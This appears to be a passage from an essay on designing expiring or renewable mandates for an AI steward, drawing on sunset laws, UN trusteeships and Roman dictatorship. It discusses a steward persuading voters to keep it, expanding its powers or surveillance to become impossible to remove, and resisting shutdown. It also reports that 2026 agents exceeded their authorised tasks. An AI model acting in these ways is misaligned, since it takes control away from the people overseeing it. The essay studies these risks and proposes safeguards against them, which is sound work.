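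By contrast, the United Nations put the former Italian colony of Somaliland under Italian trusteeship in 1950 for exactly ten years, and it became independent in July 1960, five months early. The fixed date probably helped, because nobody had to prove that Italy had governed badly to end its rule. But Italy had lost the colony in the war and held it again only because the United Nations allowed it to, so it was in no position to refuse to leave.

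### What each limit depended on

| Limit | If nobody acts | Who votes | Who can enforce an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| State convention votes | The constitution continues | Voters, then the delegates they elect, then voters again | Courts in principle, but legislatures have refused to comply |
| Sunset laws | The agency or power ends | Legislators | The legislature, which controls the agency's legal powers and money |
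| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | Unclear | A majority of the governments that had joined | Each government, for itself only |
| Mandate over South West Africa | The mandate continues | The UN General Assembly, and the inhabitants only in 1989 | The Security Council, which did not act |
| Trusteeship over Italian Somaliland | The trusteeship ends after ten years | The UN General Assembly, in advance | The United Nations, with Italy's cooperation |

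Defaults clearly matter, but these cases are hard to compare directly. Sunset laws ended about a tenth of the bodies under review outside Ohio, while the convention votes since 1984 have changed nothing. A board that licenses electrologists is much easier to give up than a constitution, though, and a state that calls a convention does not know what changes the convention will propose. The fairest comparison is between agencies with and without sunset dates, and the studies that made it disagree about whether the dates affected spending.

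Who held the vote mattered more consistently. Voters often had something to lose, or listened to people who did. Legislators decided whether to organise conventions that could weaken legislatures, and licensed professionals filled the hearings about their own licensing boards. The inhabitants of South West Africa, who had the most at stake, had no binding vote for almost seventy years.

Enforcement made the largest difference. An agency that loses its statute cannot pay its staff, and Franklin's managers had to hand over the money in 1991 because a court could order them to. South Africa lost the legal argument in 1971 but stayed in Namibia for another 18 years because it had an army there and nobody was willing to force it out. An AI steward with its own funds and means of enforcement would be in South Africa's position, whatever end date its mandate contained.

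## Designing an AI mandate that ends or must be renewed

An AI steward's mandate could have four kinds of limit. Under expiry, the mandate ends on a set date whatever anyone decides. Under renewal, it ends on a set date unless the living vote to continue it. Under review, the living examine it on set dates, and it continues unless they vote to change or end it. Under revocation, the living can end it whenever they choose.

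### Four designs

Suppose the mandate of 2030 reaches its first date in 2060 and the legislature is deadlocked. If the mandate expires or must be renewed, the steward stops. The ban on heritable gene changes then ends, and so does the watch on dangerous weapons unless someone else is ready to take it over. If the mandate is only subject to review or revocation, the steward continues both. No single default suits the whole mandate, so its writers might do better to choose one for each power.

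An expiry date lets the people who write the mandate decide when it ends. If people in 2060 are happy with the steward, they lose it anyway because an earlier generation chose that date, which is itself a mild form of dead-hand control. They could write a new mandate, and starting from scratch might make them think harder about each term. But it would also let every faction hold out for its own changes, as Madison feared.

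When its mandate ends, an AI steward has to stop acting, give up its money and passwords, explain what it has left unfinished and not interfere with its successor. If the mandate has a fixed expiry date, the steward has decades to prepare. If the mandate can be renewed, the steward must prepare for an ending that may never come, and preparing well makes it easier for voters to dismiss it. Good records help however the mandate ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template charter for companies that run AI systems, which suggests keeping records that would let someone reconstruct any sampled action within an hour.

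| Design | If nobody acts | Who decides | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The mandate ends | The writers, in advance | Hand over on a date it has known from the start |
| Renewal | The mandate ends | The living, at set dates | Prepare to hand over, and do so unless they vote to keep it |
| Review | The mandate continues | The living, at set dates | Open its work to inspection, and hand over if they vote to end it |
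| Revocation | The mandate continues | The living, at any time | Stay ready to hand over at short notice |

### What people have proposed

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a mandate that expires but can be renewed. Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to build a far more powerful AI safely. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. If people were not ready by then, they could launch the system again for another couple of centuries.

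The end date does little for anyone who lives before it. Goertzel accepted that people who finished the work in 20 years would have to wait another 180. When he considered someone noticing a fatal flaw just after the irreversible launch, his whole answer was "Oops." The nanny would be strongly inclined to avoid anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, but it would have to predict their opinion itself. The handover would not return power to people, because the successor is another AI. Somebody would have to develop that successor while the nanny had orders to prevent any technology that threatened its goals.

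MacAskill prefers much shorter terms. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them after a period such as 20 years. He finds this most compelling where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, for example on the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. The interim agreements lasted nine years, the last four of which were spent negotiating a permanent one.

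MacAskill applies the same idea to a world government in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, where "viatopia" means a society on course for a near-best future. Once people have built an AI with human-level abilities that does what they intend, the leading country would invite every other country to a convention. The delegates would have a month to write a world constitution, and they could choose a temporary one that lasts a year and is then renegotiated.

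The essay does not specify what happens if the delegates cannot agree by the end of that year. If the temporary text stays in force, anyone who likes it can block a replacement. If it lapses, the strongest country has the least to fear from failed talks, so it can demand the best terms. A temporary constitution therefore needs a fallback that nobody likes much, such as the same text with reduced powers.

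A less formal idea, from online discussions of AI risk, is to give an AI guardian a term of office. When the term ended, people could re-elect the guardian, choose a different model or do without one. In a single ballot on all three options, the guardian could win although most voters wanted it gone, for example if 40 per cent voted to keep it, 35 per cent for another model and 25 per cent for none. Voting first on whether to remove the guardian, and then on what, if anything, should replace it, would avoid this.

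The smallest mandates are probably the easiest to end. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes the "Kami", a concept from Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. A Kami is an AI that serves one community, with deliberately limited computing power and reach, and shuts down unless the community renews it. A county historical society might keep one to search a century of local deeds and newspapers. If the members let it lapse, they would have to search the archive themselves, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

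Plans for today's AI systems mostly rely on review and revocation. The template charter mentioned above provides for a review every year and whenever the rules that apply to the organisation change. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) treats permission to operate an AI as an ongoing status. A regulator could suspend or revoke a system's certificate after a serious incident, if the evidence supporting the certificate proved wrong, if the system changed beyond what the regulator had approved, or if policy changed. A public log would show insurers, regulators and operators the same status at the same time.

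*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which concerns commercial contracts, divides revocation into two parts. The technical part cuts off the AI's access to a system, while the legal part ends its authority and settles the status of anything it does afterwards. A steward's mandate would need both. South Africa, for example, lost its legal authority over Namibia in 1966 but kept practical control for more than twenty years.

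### Rost's six tests

In the restrained arrangement that Rost describes, human institutions must reauthorise the AI's role at intervals and can also suspend or dissolve it. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements and finds that it fails four, even assuming that the AI tries to carry out its mandate.

| Requirement | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
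| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
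| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Rost's argument suggests that a renewal vote may not be an independent safeguard. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still be controlled effectively, because legislators can see what has happened to prices, question its managers and replace them. If one check is weak, the others still work. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, the checks weaken together, because understanding its reasons, judging its performance, contesting its decisions and voting on whether to keep it all require someone able to evaluate it.

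The framework draws on democratic theory, which requires citizens to be able to follow and challenge their rulers, so a ruler whose reasoning nobody can follow was always likely to fail its tests. Rost responds that existing institutions get varied results on the tests. This is only partly convincing, because all those institutions depend on human overseers who can more or less keep up. Their results cannot show whether an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow could pass.

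Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more hopeful about borrowing from administrative law. Government agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. The law therefore limits what a legislature may delegate and sets procedures that agencies must follow. Some of these rules should carry over to an AI steward. An auditor who could not judge the steward's climate policy could still check whether it had published its plans in advance and kept to its budget. This would give voters reliable evidence about its conduct, though a steward can follow every procedure and still make bad decisions.

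Rost also identifies three ways for an AI's role to grow between votes. Legislators may give it more work because it did the first job well. The AI may exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards because the action succeeded. Its work may also be defined so vaguely that it can expand, as when control of the climate becomes control of farming. By 2060, voters might face a steward with much more power than the one people approved in 2030. Separate votes on each power would help, because voters could take back control of farming without ending the AI's monitoring of weapons.

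### How long a term should be

A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration, shows how the best length of a term depends on the pace of change. Suppose that each renewal costs *c*, including the campaign and the uncertainty beforehand. A new mandate does no harm, but as it gets out of date it does more each year, and the yearly harm grows by *d* every year until the next renewal corrects it. Over a term of *T* years, the average harm is *dT*/2 a year, so the total yearly cost is

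*c*/*T* + *dT*/2

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/*d*)

If a renewal costs 2 days of the country's economic output and the yearly harm grows by a hundredth of a day's output each year (*d* = 0.01), the best term is 20 years. If the world changes 100 times faster, so that *d* is 1, the best term is only 2 years.

In this model, a term half or twice the ideal length loses only 25 per cent more output, so there is little point in arguing about whether 19 years is better than 25. Ignoring a large change of pace does much more harm. Keeping the 20-year term in the fast-changing world would lose about 10 days' output a year, five times as much as a 2-year term.

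The model assumes that every renewal puts the mandate right, which the record of sunset laws makes doubtful. If a renewal has only a chance *p* of correcting the terms and otherwise leaves them as they were, the best term becomes

*T* = √(2*c*/*d*) × √(*p*/(2 − *p*))

With the original figures and a 1 in 10 chance that renewal makes a real correction, the best term falls from 20 years to under 5. If renewal never corrects anything, shortening the term does not help.

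The model also leaves out accidents. Suppose that each renewal has a 2 per cent chance of failing by mistake, and that losing the steward would mean losing 1,000 days' output. That adds 20 days' output to the expected loss from each renewal, and the best term rises to about 66 years. Because the best term depends on how much harm a lapse would do, a ban on a catastrophic weapon should not have the same term as a rule about school lunches. The model also omits the steward's growing power, and so the danger that a long term gives a steward time to make itself impossible to remove.

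Since nobody can predict the pace of change decades ahead, the mandate's term could adjust to it. MacAskill suggests that a law might end after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, so that it expires sooner if they think faster. But if the use of computation doubled every year, an allowance equal to 20 years at the starting rate would run out in about four years, and a second allowance of the same size would run out about a year later. The allowance would have to grow, and someone other than the steward would have to measure the computation used.

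A mandate could also come up for a decision when an important event occurs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends that documents governing AI list the events that make them invalid, a date by which someone must re-examine them anyway, and the person responsible for starting the re-examination. It takes the idea from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. In the 2030 mandate, the gene ban could come up for a vote as soon as an independent medical body declared a heritable treatment safe. Patients would not have to wait for the next scheduled vote, and the steward would not decide when to hold it.

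### Whether people can afford to end it

A renewal vote is a real choice only if people could live with either result. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who observes that ending an AI agent may be impractical where it would cause serious economic loss. This would clearly apply to a steward that had run the power grid and the drug supply for 30 years, especially if nobody else remembered how to do the work.

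The problem grows over time because the people who end the mandate would bear the losses from the handover, while many of the benefits would go to people born later. Suppose the steward does harm worth 1 day's output a year, and replacing it would mean losing 30 days' output. Voters who look only as far as the next renewal date, 20 years away, would compare a loss of 20 days with a loss of 30 and renew. Over a century, five such renewals would lose 100 days' output, more than three times the loss from ending the mandate at the start. Perpetual family trusts have a similar defect, since the generation that closes one exposes its children to the tax.

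The best remedy is to prepare for the exit in advance. The mandate could set aside money every year for a handover, as owners of nuclear power stations do for dismantling them. It could also require a second operator, human or AI, to keep running part of each service to preserve the skills. Regular shutdown drills would test whether these arrangements worked. The most demanding version would hold the renewal vote while the steward was switched off. People would then vote with some experience of life without it, and it would stay off unless they chose to bring it back.

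This should be enough for electricity, medicine and most other services. The spare capacity would be hard to maintain, however, because voters may stop funding it if it looks wasteful while the steward is working well. Weapons monitoring is harder still to back up, since a month without inspections might give someone enough time to build a weapon. The only safe replacement might be another AI already doing the same job. Voters could then switch stewards, but perhaps could not do without one.

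### A steward that can sway the vote

When an AI steward's mandate comes up for renewal, the steward may also be the most persuasive advocate for renewing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main ones, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

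The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done paid research. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

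If 60 per cent of voters wanted to end a mandate and the steward won over 48 per cent of them, 31 per cent of all voters would still want to end it. A real campaign would probably have much less effect, because the study's participants had volunteered for a conversation and nobody argued the other side. But even a small fraction of this effect could decide a close vote.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, which is also worrying because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

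When the researchers made an AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. A mandate could impose the same limit on the steward during a campaign, although a slow AI, unlike a human debater, could still talk to millions of people at once. A simpler rule would allow the steward only one published statement.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A mandate could therefore require two votes about a year apart, with the steward silent on the subject in between. That should remove most of the effect of a last-minute campaign, but for a year nobody would know whether the steward will stay.

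Both remedies are designed for campaigns, but a steward might influence the vote without campaigning. If people asked it for advice every day for 20 years, its influence would have no chance to fade. Even if it did not intend to influence the vote, honest answers from a confident and helpful adviser could make people reluctant to lose it. Voters would need statistics from an office that the steward does not run. They would also need advice from AI systems built by companies other than the steward's developer because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies supplying persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. These measures would improve the vote, but they would probably not be enough against a steward much more persuasive than the systems of 2026.

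### Short terms that grow longer

A short term may not stay short, because a ruler may use each period in power to secure a longer one, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". The scope of a mandate can grow in a similar way. A steward might begin with a few rules that everyone accepts and acquire more with each renewal, without anyone planning it.

Rome's dictatorship is a good historical example of a time-limited mandate. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for six months at most and only to preserve the existing constitution. According to Rost, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, then took it for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. The six-month limit had depended on other Romans being able to punish a dictator who ignored it.

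Regular votes do not guarantee that a mandate will ever end. Suppose the first renewal vote has a 30 per cent chance of ending it. If that chance stayed the same at every vote, the mandate would have a 97 per cent chance of ending within ten votes. But if the steward became harder to remove and the chance halved each time, there would be only about a 49 per cent chance that a vote would ever end the mandate, no matter how many were held.

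*Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes a benign case of repeated extension, in which a country that leads in AI pauses development for a month, finds that it needs longer to think, and extends the pause. One reader objected that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions could also describe a world sliding gradually into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year. Since both descriptions could fit the same events, the best test is probably whether the next vote to extend could fail as easily as the last one, and whether the same people will take part in it.

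The obvious remedy is a permanent rule that no term may be longer than the one before, along with a ban on the steward drafting its own renewal. Any new power should lapse at the next renewal date unless voters approve it separately. These rules would stop a legislature from granting a steward longer and longer terms, as happened with Caesar.

A steward could become more powerful even if its terms stayed the same length. In his essay on persistence for Forethought, MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help those in power prevent disasters from new technology as well as keep their position. A steward might build such a system for good reasons and still end up much harder to remove. Before each renewal vote, outside auditors could compare the steward's capabilities with those it had at the previous vote, and the mandate could require it to give up any new capability that voters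 had not approved. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the steward to give up the capability.

### Whether the AI would stop

Every design except a purely advisory review eventually depends on the AI obeying an instruction to stop. During 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases, some during safety tests, in which their agents went beyond the systems and tasks they were authorised to work on. The agents overstepped while pursuing a task, which is different from refusing to be replaced, and people eventually stopped them. But a steward in its last year would also have unfinished tasks, and far more access than a test system. Current AI systems do not respect limits reliably enough for the people writing a mandate to trust a written end date alone.

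Rost sets out the possible reasons why a highly capable AI would accept a shutdown it could resist. It might value accepting correction, but building such an AI is the alignment problem again. Its design might make resistance impossible however capable it was, but nobody has shown how to do this. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the highly capable AI in question. Rost also leaves open the possibility that an AI might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust was the best way to govern. Relying on that would be unwise, because the same AI might later reason its way to a different conclusion.

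The better remedy is to make the steward's power depend on other people's continued cooperation. Its access to bank accounts, power stations and laboratories could expire each month unless several independent institutions renewed it. Banks and utilities could check a public log, like the one in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, to see when to refuse the steward's instructions.

The same method would help with the steward's sub-agents. Kolt cites the observation that stopping an AI agent may require action against each of its sub-agents. If a steward had 10,000 of them and a stop order failed for 1 in 1,000, ten would still be running. In the template charter, no agent may hold a right that the agent above it lacks. If the steward's permissions lapsed, every permission it had passed on would lapse too, and no one would have to find all 10,000 sub-agents.

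This would probably be enough for a steward that manages money or public services, because other people would control the things it needs. It would not be enough for one that commands its own robots, power supply and weapons, since it could ignore an expired permission as South Africa ignored the United Nations. People could avoid this problem by never giving a steward those things, but one that prevents secret weapons programmes may need the power to enter a laboratory by force, and people may want it to keep that power when other institutions are failing. Nobody yet has a remedy that clearly suffices for that mandate, so its writers should assume that they may be making a permanent appointment, whatever end date they set.
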